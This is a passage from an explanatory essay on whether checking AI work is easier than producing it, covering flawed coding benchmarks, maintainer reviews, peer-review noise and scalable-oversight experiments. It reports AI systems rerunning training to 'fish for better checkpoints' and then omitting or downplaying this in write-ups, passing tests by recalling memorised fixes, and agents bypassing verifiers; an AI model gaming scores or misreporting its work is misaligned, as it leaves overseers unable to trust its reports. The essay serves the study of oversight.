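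The five tests show that the function handles five names correctly. The programmer can't test every name, since there are about 209 billion possible names of eight lowercase letters alone. She has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and she is likely to overlook the same cases in her tests as in her code. If she had thought of line breaks, she would probably have written the function correctly.

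A test suite that covers everything ordinary users do can still miss a security hole. Few ordinary users would enter a line break in a username, but an attacker might look for software that accepts one. "alice" can look the same on a page with or without a line break, so someone could register the version with the line break and pass for the original user.

Tests also show little about how easy the code will be to maintain. Django had the same faulty pattern in two places, one for names in basic Latin letters and one for names in any alphabet. A developer who fixed only one of them would pass every test that checked that one.

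Finally, the specification itself may be wrong. The repaired function still accepts "аlice" with a Cyrillic first letter that looks just like the Latin one. The code follows the rule, which allows letters without specifying an alphabet. The people who run the website have to decide whether the rule should allow this, because a test based on the rule can't settle it.

### When tests reject correct code

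AI developers use tests to grade coding models at scale. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects and the changes that fixed them. A model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass two sets of tests it can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set already passed and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else those tests cover. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

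In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of them:

- In 49, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix that the problem report didn't specify.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the report didn't mention.
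- The other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`. The report never mentions that name, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different name. In another case, the developers fixed three faults in one change. The report describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

Flaws like these lower the tests' true positive rate, because they reject correct code. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except those would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may therefore have come from faulty tests.

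A model can also pass an unfair test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` option that the problem report did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had added this option. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recite details of some problems or their fixes.

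OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified. Others have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. Overly strict tests understate a model's ability and low-coverage tests overstate it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

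### When code that passes is not acceptable

In an open-source project, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed the changes much as they normally would, without being told who or what had written them.

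Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. To estimate the inconsistency, METR also had maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

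The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Estimates of what a model can do depend heavily on which standard is used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. METR cautions that these estimates are rough.

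The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Each model also had only one attempt at each problem, while a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the work. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the complaints.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. They found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random. A test can also be unfair even if the changes it rejected were faulty for other reasons. As with the faulty answer keys in physics, unfair tests should account for a larger share of failures as models improve.

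*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. It was made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Some of their criteria are "blockers", and a change that fails any blocker scores zero. The other criteria determine the scores of changes that pass every blocker.

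FrontierCode combines ordinary tests with several other checks. One runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault. Another limits which files the model may change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. To catch errors in the grading, the maintainers write a deliberately wrong solution and try to get it accepted, then write a correct but unusual one and see if it fails. Running these checks takes little human effort, but preparing them takes about a working week per task.

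In one task, the model has to create a `LOG_WARNING` function and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning, but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The warning looks the same either way, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.

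Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and more requirements that the instructions don't state. For example, if the instructions describe a fault in one part of the code and a related part has the same fault, the model should fix both, as Django's developers did with the username pattern. Scores are lower than on version 1.1, especially for the weaker models.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
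|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. This may mean that weaker models are worse at working out what a user wants but hasn't said. But Cognition also made the tasks larger and drew them from more projects, so the unstated requirements may explain only part of the change. The scores also depend on the opinions of particular maintainers, and METR found that maintainers often disagree with earlier merge decisions.

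### Tasks that no agent passes

People tend to conclude that a task is hard when every model fails it. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) checked whether this is true for a benchmark in which AI agents work on a computer by typing commands and a program called a verifier checks the result. They examined the records of 639 tasks and 28,801 runs from the development of the benchmark's third version. For 125 of the tasks, no agent had passed in an ordinary run, meaning one without instructions to cheat.

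The records also include runs of each author's own solution, known as the reference solution, runs with an empty solution, and runs in which an agent was free to pass by any available means. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues applied the following rules to the 125 tasks in order and stopped at the first that fitted:

1. If the reference solution fails, the task has a broken reference solution (14 tasks).
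2. If technical breakdowns caused at least half of the ordinary failures, the task counts as an infrastructure failure (8 tasks).
3. If there is strong evidence that an agent can get past the verifier without doing the task, the task is passable only by a bypass (4 tasks). A suspicious score isn't enough. The evidence has to be independent of the score.
4. If the records contain at least one run of the reference solution, and every such run passed, the task is a "certified-unsolved candidate" (78 tasks).
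5. Any remaining task is unresolved (21 tasks).

Two tasks with a pass rate of 0% show why such a score needs this kind of investigation. In one, the author's solution worked, but agents failed all 33 ordinary runs, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens. This is evidence that they lacked an ability. In the other, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any substantial work, so the score is not evidence that the agents lacked an ability.

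The evidence for calling these 78 tasks "certified" is limited. For 53 of them, the records contain only one run of the reference solution, which might not work every time. Requiring at least two successful runs would leave 25 tasks. A working reference solution also shows only that the verifier accepts one approach, and it might reject other correct ones, as the tests that required `get_annotation` did. The agents may have failed while setting up the software, before reaching the part that was meant to be hard. Some of the 78 tasks may also have bypasses that nobody has found.

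The overall split doesn't depend much on the cut-off for technical breakdowns, since nearby values would change the label of only one to three tasks. Individual judgments were less reliable, and the automatic judges agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 disputed runs.

The tasks that the benchmark's organisers rejected are further evidence that a low pass rate can have several causes. Agents passed tasks rejected as too easy 64% of the time on average. They passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time and broken or erratic ones 18% of the time. A sound but difficult task could have a similarly low pass rate.

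Pass rates are a common measure of solving difficulty, and Zhou and colleagues used them for mathematics problems with known answers. In software, a pass rate depends on both the task's difficulty and the checker's errors. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also tried measuring effort, by counting the fewest tokens any agent used to pass each task. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for those they passed often. This measure can distinguish among solved tasks, but it can't be applied to the 125 that no agent solved. It also depends on how wordy the agents are.

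### Finding a bug, confirming it and ruling one out

Finding the fault in the username function required someone to think of trying a name with a line break. Anyone can then confirm the fault by running the function on that name. Showing that no fault remains is harder, because the reviewer has to consider every possible input. An expert can do this for a one-line function by reading the pattern. No procedure can do it for every program, since none can even determine whether any given program halts. A programmer can sometimes prove that a particular program is correct, but someone still has to check the formal statement, as with proofs in Lean.

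While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition saw an example of the difference between finding a flaw and confirming it. An AI agent auditing the tasks discovered a security vulnerability in code that an open-source project had already accepted, so the project's own reviewers had evidently missed it. A person then reviewed the finding, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

If bugs are hard to find but easy to confirm, an AI critic that points them out should make people better reviewers. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early test of this idea at OpenAI. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes, and the researchers used these examples to train a model to point out flaws. The trained critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but this was a fairly easy test because the critic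 had trained on bugs of the same kind.

The researchers then gave people programs written by a model and asked them to decide which were faulty. The researchers knew from existing tests which programs worked, but the participants couldn't run the programs or write tests. People who had help from the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

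A critic can find more bugs without making people more accurate. A critic that objected to every program would never miss a faulty one, but its objections wouldn't help anyone tell good programs from bad. Reviewers have to dismiss false alarms as well as confirm real bugs, and dismissing a false alarm may require understanding the code in detail. Leike's results don't show whether this happened. He hoped a stronger model would produce a clearer effect.

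Models have become much stronger since 2024, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers a more recent comparison of AI and human reviewers, though they judged benchmark tasks rather than ordinary code changes. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by reading the code, running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken.

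The engineers and the process using AI agents differed most on tests that would let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent process did so in 4.1%. To notice this fault, a reviewer has to think of what the tests failed to check. The agents may have overlooked some of these gaps, but the engineers may also have been too strict, and OpenAI had no independent ground truth to settle the question. Both groups reviewed only tasks the filter had picked out, so the comparison also can't measure how many faults the filter missed. OpenAI still considers AI agents increasingly useful for this work because they make it practical to check large benchmarks in depth.

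Heumann's AI reviewer had a different weakness, because it believed the comments in the code. A reviewer who reads only the author's explanation is judging how persuasive it is, and a dishonest author could exploit this. In an earlier essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, but he is less sure about code that the reviewer can't run. Running a program to see what it does could be dangerous if an AI system might have hidden something harmful in it. Leike suggests that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. The overseer would then have to do the work she had hoped to delegate.

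## How do the two come apart in open-ended judgment?

Reviewers can't test an essay or a piece of advice by running it, as they usually can with a program. Suppose a town council asks an AI system how to make a dangerous junction safer, and the system takes a minute to recommend a roundabout. Three obstacles could make this plan hard for the councillors to judge.

It may take years to find out whether an answer was right. If the junction averages two serious crashes a year and the roundabout would halve that, the council should expect three crashes in the first three years instead of six. But an unchanged junction would have three or fewer over the same period about 15% of the time by luck, so even that result would leave some doubt.

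The councillors may also disagree about what a good plan is. The roundabout would take land from a park, which some of them care about more than others do. Or they may lack the expertise to check the plan, which may depend on a traffic forecast with a mistake that an engineer would notice in an hour but the councillors would miss even after a week.

The council can learn the crash rate by waiting, and an engineer can check the forecast, but neither determines how the council should weigh crashes against a park.

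### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists studied this problem long before AI. In 1970 Philip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge before they pay, such as a coat, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. A patient who loses a healthy appendix recovers just as she would have from a necessary operation, so she never finds out that the operation was unnecessary.

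Leike describes a similar market for nutritional supplements in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Supplements often lack the benefits or the dose that their makers claim, and some contain harmful contaminants. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take them and see how they feel. Leike observes that low-quality products often flood a market when individual buyers can't evaluate them and governments do little to regulate them.

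Much of the advice people get from AI systems is a credence good too. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a supplement can tell whether the answer is clear and friendly, but she may never learn whether it is right. If developers train the model on ratings like hers, they mostly reward clarity and friendliness, and they can also make its wrong answers more convincing.

Whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer. A laboratory can measure what is in a pill, and a pathologist can examine a removed appendix. Patients who can do neither may ask a second doctor who won't earn anything from the operation. An overseer could also ask a second AI system, which would help as long as the two systems don't make the same mistakes.

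### When the request doesn't determine the answer

A second opinion doesn't help if there is no right answer to find. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, classifies tasks by how far the request determines the correct output. The measure is a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output Y before reading the request X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty reading the request removes. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

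Suppose a host asks a model to choose one of eight party menus, each equally likely to be the right one. The choice has three bits of uncertainty. The host asks for cold vegetarian food, which rules out all but two menus. This removes two of the three bits, so R* is 2/3. The model can only guess between the last two menus, however capable it is.

If the choice depends on whether a guest is allergic to nuts, the host can add that fact to the request. Majumdar calls such a task "ideally verifiable" because enough information would settle it. If the choice instead depends on which menu is more elegant, there may be no fact to add, and the task is "unverifiable". In arithmetic and formal proof, the request already determines the answer, so R* is 1 and the task is "fully verifiable".

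"Unverifiable" is therefore narrower than "hard to check". Proofs are fully verifiable by this definition, even one as hard to referee as Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Medical diagnosis is ideally verifiable because more tests can help, even if a particular patient can't afford them or won't live to see the results. The definition covers disputes about the standard, but not how long a check takes or who can do it.

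Whether an answer can be verified also depends on whose opinion counts. Majumdar treats a user's style preferences as information the user could supply. On that view, writing a speech the mayor will like is ideally verifiable, but writing a good speech isn't. An overseer can often make a task checkable by choosing a standard in this way. For example, the council could ask for the plan that prevents the most crashes per pound. Every councillor might then accept the resulting ranking while still disagreeing about the park.

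Majumdar also compares benchmarks on which the leading models have similar scores, a sign that progress has stalled. On mathematics tests of this kind, the top scores are nearly perfect, but on most writing tests they are well below the maximum. We would expect this if good writing has no single standard, but judging errors could also hold scores down, as faulty answer keys did in physics.

### A thousand hours to write, twelve to review

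Leike thinks evaluating something is easier than producing it in many fields where people rely on judgment. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies spend much less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working. If these assessments carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that skipped the assessments would outcompete the rest.

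He also gives exceptions. You can write your own signature more easily than someone else can tell whether a squiggle is yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard.

Leike's most precise example is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, but four reviewers can assess it in a total of 12 hours, at three hours each. When two committees review the same papers, they agree on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and they agree 94% of the time on which papers deserve a talk or a "spotlight". Leike considers this agreement remarkably high, given that writing a paper takes about 80 times as long as reviewing it.

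The figures come from an experiment at the 2021 conference, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The organisers picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. By the time the first reviews came out, 882 of these papers remained. Both committees accepted 99 of them, both rejected 462, and they disagreed on 203. Authors withdrew the remaining 118 after seeing their reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count those as agreements.

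Chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have agreed to accept about 5% (0.227 × 0.227) and to reject about 60% (0.773 × 0.773), for a total of 65%. The real committees' agreement was 12 points higher. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Krumdick and colleagues used for AI judges, is about 0.34. Without the withdrawn papers, agreement falls to 73% and kappa to 0.31.

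The 94% agreement is even less impressive, because it looks high only as a result of both committees passing over nearly every paper. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees therefore disagreed about 48 papers, while two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about 52.

The table shows what happens as the committees become less selective. The second row leaves out accepted papers that the committees marked as borderline, and the last row adds borderline rejections.

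| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 89% |
| Without borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 79.7% | 73.1% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 77.0% | 64.9% | 51% |
| With borderline rejections | 34.4% | 70.6% | 54.9% | 43% |

Raw agreement is highest in the first row, where the committees did barely better than chance. A research group could report high agreement between its judges just by asking them to pick very few items.

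The committees still agreed more often than they would have by guessing. If one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% if the first had rejected it. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16%. But the committees reached opposite unanimous verdicts on 24 papers.

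The result doesn't seem limited to one year. In the first such experiment, at the 2014 conference, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the same kind of noise from the ordinary reviews of ICLR, another large conference. Its simulation for 2021, with three reviewers per paper, matches the disagreement that the NeurIPS organisers measured that year.

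More reading time might not help much. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) reanalysed the 2014 scores and adjusted for some reviewers being more generous than others. About half of the remaining variation came from opinions that a reviewer didn't share with the paper's other reviewers. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, and around a third of the time they disagreed about which was better. They had enough time and expertise to judge the papers, so they were probably applying different standards.

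### Why agreement is not accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but the committees wouldn't be choosing the best papers. Agreement between judges can't provide a true positive or true negative rate, because both require ground truth.

Cortes and Lawrence used citations as a rough substitute for ground truth, counting how many each paper had received seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but detectable (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

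This is partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect when one variable barely changes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, because they partly reflect fashion, and acceptance at a famous conference may itself attract them.

Leike calls academic research notoriously difficult to evaluate, and claims only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The committee can't be wrong about whether a paper succeeds at that task, because its decision defines success. If the task is to advance knowledge, the 12 hours of reviewing produce a judgment that predicts another committee's judgment better than chance, but it is unknown how accurately it identifies papers that advance knowledge.

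### Who would notice a bad air conditioner?

People also evaluate work they couldn't do themselves when they buy a product or hire a contractor. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of debate, thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. An ordinary computer scientist can recognise an important new idea she would never have had, and a customer can test a graphics processor without knowing how to make one.

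John Wentworth thinks people check much less than they suppose. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this is the main source of his disagreements with Christiano about AI, though one commenter says this isn't an accurate account of Christiano's views. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, desk, chair or refrigerator, he would find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws, because buyers who don't notice a flaw won't pay extra for a product without it.

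His best-known example, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, is a portable air conditioner that is among the top-rated models on Amazon, with an average of 4.7 stars out of 5. It takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window through a hose. Warm air from outside then enters the house to replace the air that left. The owner feels the cool air from the machine but doesn't blame the machine for the warm air arriving elsewhere. A second hose, supplying outside air to carry away the heat, would solve the problem.

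In *Preregistration*, Wentworth recounts that several readers disagreed. They thought that single-hose machines work fine, that the loss of efficiency is modest, and that official efficiency ratings already account for it. He then tested a machine with one hose and with two. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, he estimates that adding the second hose, which costs about $20, roughly doubled the machine's performance, though with a large margin of error.

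If his estimate is roughly right, thousands of satisfied customers can overlook a serious flaw that is cheap to fix. But the case also partly supports Christiano, because Wentworth spotted the problem from a photograph, and anyone could follow his explanation of it. Wentworth argues more broadly that experts, like consumers, probably have blind spots. This is harder to test. He thinks it could be done by researching many ordinary products in depth, but that would take a lot of resources.

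The best reply to Wentworth accepts that most products have hidden flaws. A commenter on his post says he doesn't care about defects he hasn't noticed in his refrigerator, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Someone who buys a mediocre chair is still better off than if she had tried to make one. Christiano adds that deceiving a buyer is often harder than satisfying her. A company that tries its hardest to make a processor customers will think is useful will usually make one that is useful. Making a convincing fake is possible but much harder, and Christiano expects that recognising a good argument against the fake would be easier than coming up with one.

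Wentworth answers that the buyer gets only the properties she checks. She can check in the shop that a chair holds her weight and feels comfortable. But if it makes her hold her neck at a slightly awkward angle, the pain may start only after hours at her desk, and she may never connect it with the chair. He makes the same argument about hiring experts. A client who knows nothing about programming can see that a program runs, but she won't think to ask whether the next programmer can understand it. The maintainers in METR's study did ask such questions, which is partly why they rejected so many changes that had passed the tests.

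For AI safety, Wentworth needs only a modest version of his claim. Suppose a plan for controlling a powerful AI system must have 20 properties to work, and an overseer can check only 19 of them. The plan will fail if it lacks the last one, whereas a chair with 19 out of 20 good properties would still be a good buy. Delegating the plan is therefore unsafe if even one essential property is hard to check.

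This gets worse when problems are slow to appear. Another commenter lists inventions that looked promising until people had built and sold them, including supersonic airliners, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil. Their problems sometimes took decades to become clear, though buyers could at least switch to something else afterwards.

Christiano's argument is most convincing for work where delegation only has to produce a better result than doing it yourself and a bad result can be replaced, while Wentworth's is most convincing where a single overlooked flaw could do irreversible damage. Whether AI systems can take over safety research depends partly on how much of that research is of the first kind.

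### Scores, experiments and arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating research depends on its type. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test, and the evaluator only has to check whether it went up. A second type, which Carlsmith thinks includes a lot of safety research, looks like normal science, where researchers run experiments, form hypotheses and test their predictions. People have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science, so he is optimistic that they can evaluate this safety research too. A third type, conceptual research, consists of arguments that nobody can yet test by experiment or formal proof. An overall case that a new AI system is safe may depend on such arguments. People can only evaluate them by thinking about and discussing them, which Carlsmith considers a relatively weak method.

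An idea can move from one category to another. General relativity began as a conceptual advance, but it explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury and predicted how much the sun would bend starlight, so astronomers could test it.

Research can be hard to check even when it has a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after an adjustment for the extra training time it needed.

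The models' write-ups were more favorable. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail but did not make clear that these methods contributed little and drew on earlier work.

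Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. The score still helped by giving the Epoch researchers something definite to investigate. But they also had to read the transcripts, compare training times and know the earlier literature. Peer reviewers do some of the same kind of work, but they rarely have transcripts.

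### Two papers and the people who knew the answer

Developers have also tested AI systems that do research by submitting the systems' papers to conferences. The first problem is that review decisions are noisy. On the NeurIPS figures, a paper that one committee rejected has a 15% chance of acceptance by another. A developer who submitted ten such papers would have an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and could announce that one without mentioning the rejections. The chance would be lower for clearly bad papers, but generating more of them costs little.

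Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this with what they call shadow evaluations. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet published them. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The research teams then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

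One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human teams. But they gave up on their best ideas after small tests, and they wrote papers that the reviewers found almost unreadable. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind would work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy.

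These reviewers were about as well placed to judge as anyone could be, because they had spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues overcame the lack of expertise by finding people who had already solved the problem, so their method doesn't work for unsolved problems. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases but consider the papers too poor for bias to explain the verdicts. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures reappeared. The sample is only two questions, and newer models may do better.

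To run a similar test on a purely conceptual question, people would first have to agree on who had answered it correctly. Carlsmith notes that people disagree even about which existing safety research is good. Leike responds to this worry by arguing that the difficulty isn't specific to AI, because if people can't recognise good safety research, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution.

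Carlsmith points out, however, that readers judge a piece of work partly by the process that produced it. When a colleague presents an argument, they usually have good reason to think that she is trying to get it right. They have less reason to think this about an AI system, as the reruns in Epoch's test illustrate, so they have to examine its work more closely.

He is still fairly optimistic, because AI systems could first do large amounts of experimental research on better ways to evaluate AI work, and people could then apply those methods to conceptual research. This plan depends on people catching the errors in the experimental research, so it would fail in the scenario Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which ten studies share one false assumption.

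### Can AI systems judge open-ended work?

AI reviewers might take over some of the work if experts are too scarce to check everything. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to several AI reviewers. One of them, a separate agent that could see only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision.

The AI reviewer's criticisms were often the same as the experts'. One expert complained that the personality traits in the first paper seemed hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had also called them "hand-picked". Nguyen objected to the "proof by example", and the AI reviewer had written that six unsuccessful statistics don't establish that no advantage exists. But it listed these fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents gave all the problems similar weight and added caveats instead of changing the research.

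Because both papers were bad, the experiment can show only whether the AI reviewer rejects bad papers, not whether it can tell good research from bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't establish the reviewer's accuracy.

The AI reviewers also disagreed with one another. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised heavily, and both agents gave its praise too much weight in their final reports. An author who can consult several reviewers and quote only the most favourable review has the same advantage as a developer who submits ten papers and announces only the one that was accepted.

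Another recent paper, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), leaves the question open. It describes a coding agent that chose its own research questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The study didn't compare these ratings with human decisions, so it's unclear what quality a "borderline" rating indicates.

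Benchmark scores aren't a reliable substitute for an expert's opinion either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability. Open-ended tasks also rarely have the kind of reference answer that helped the AI judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment. Testing whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research requires both good and bad papers, and experts have to agree on which are which.

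## What have easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong experiments measured?

Most experiments on supervising models beyond their overseers' ability use questions with known answers, because experts often disagree on questions such as which research is good. Researchers hide some of the answers from the model, or replace them with less reliable ones, to imitate an overseer who can't supply correct labels. How much we can learn about oversight from the results depends on how closely this setup resembles the real situation.

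### Training on easy questions

School science questions are cheaper to label than university ones, and the labels usually contain fewer mistakes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that learns only from easier questions can answer harder ones. They defined hardness as labelling difficulty, in terms of "human ability to correctly label the data". They measured it by a question's school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. They also used one measure of how hard the question was for models.

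In the main experiment, Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, read eight or ten solved examples and then answered hard questions. The test questions and the number of examples stayed the same, and only the hardness of the examples varied. Hase and colleagues compared three accuracies, all on the hard questions: with easy examples (Easy), with hard examples (Hard) and with no examples (Unsupervised). They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

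supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Suppose the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones. The easy examples add 8 points and the hard ones add 10, so the easy examples recover 80% of the gain from hard ones.

Recovery was usually between 70% and 100% on school science, university science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. High-school examples helped the model with university questions as much as university examples did. Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On university questions, recovery was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

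The labels in this experiment are the answers themselves, so the overseer's task of labelling a question is nearly the same as solving it, and the question's school grade is a reasonable stand-in for the difficulty of both. Some of the other measures are less convincing. An eight-step arithmetic problem takes longer to label than a two-step one, but a careful adult can label either. The measures also correlate only weakly with one another, so they can't all closely approximate people's ability to label. The experiment also didn't test how hard answers are to check, because no overseer judged a candidate answer.

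Hase and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that they could only use questions people had already labelled reliably, because they needed correct answers to score the model. They warn that the results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also couldn't rule out that some of the test questions were in the models' training data.

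### When the hard labels contain mistakes

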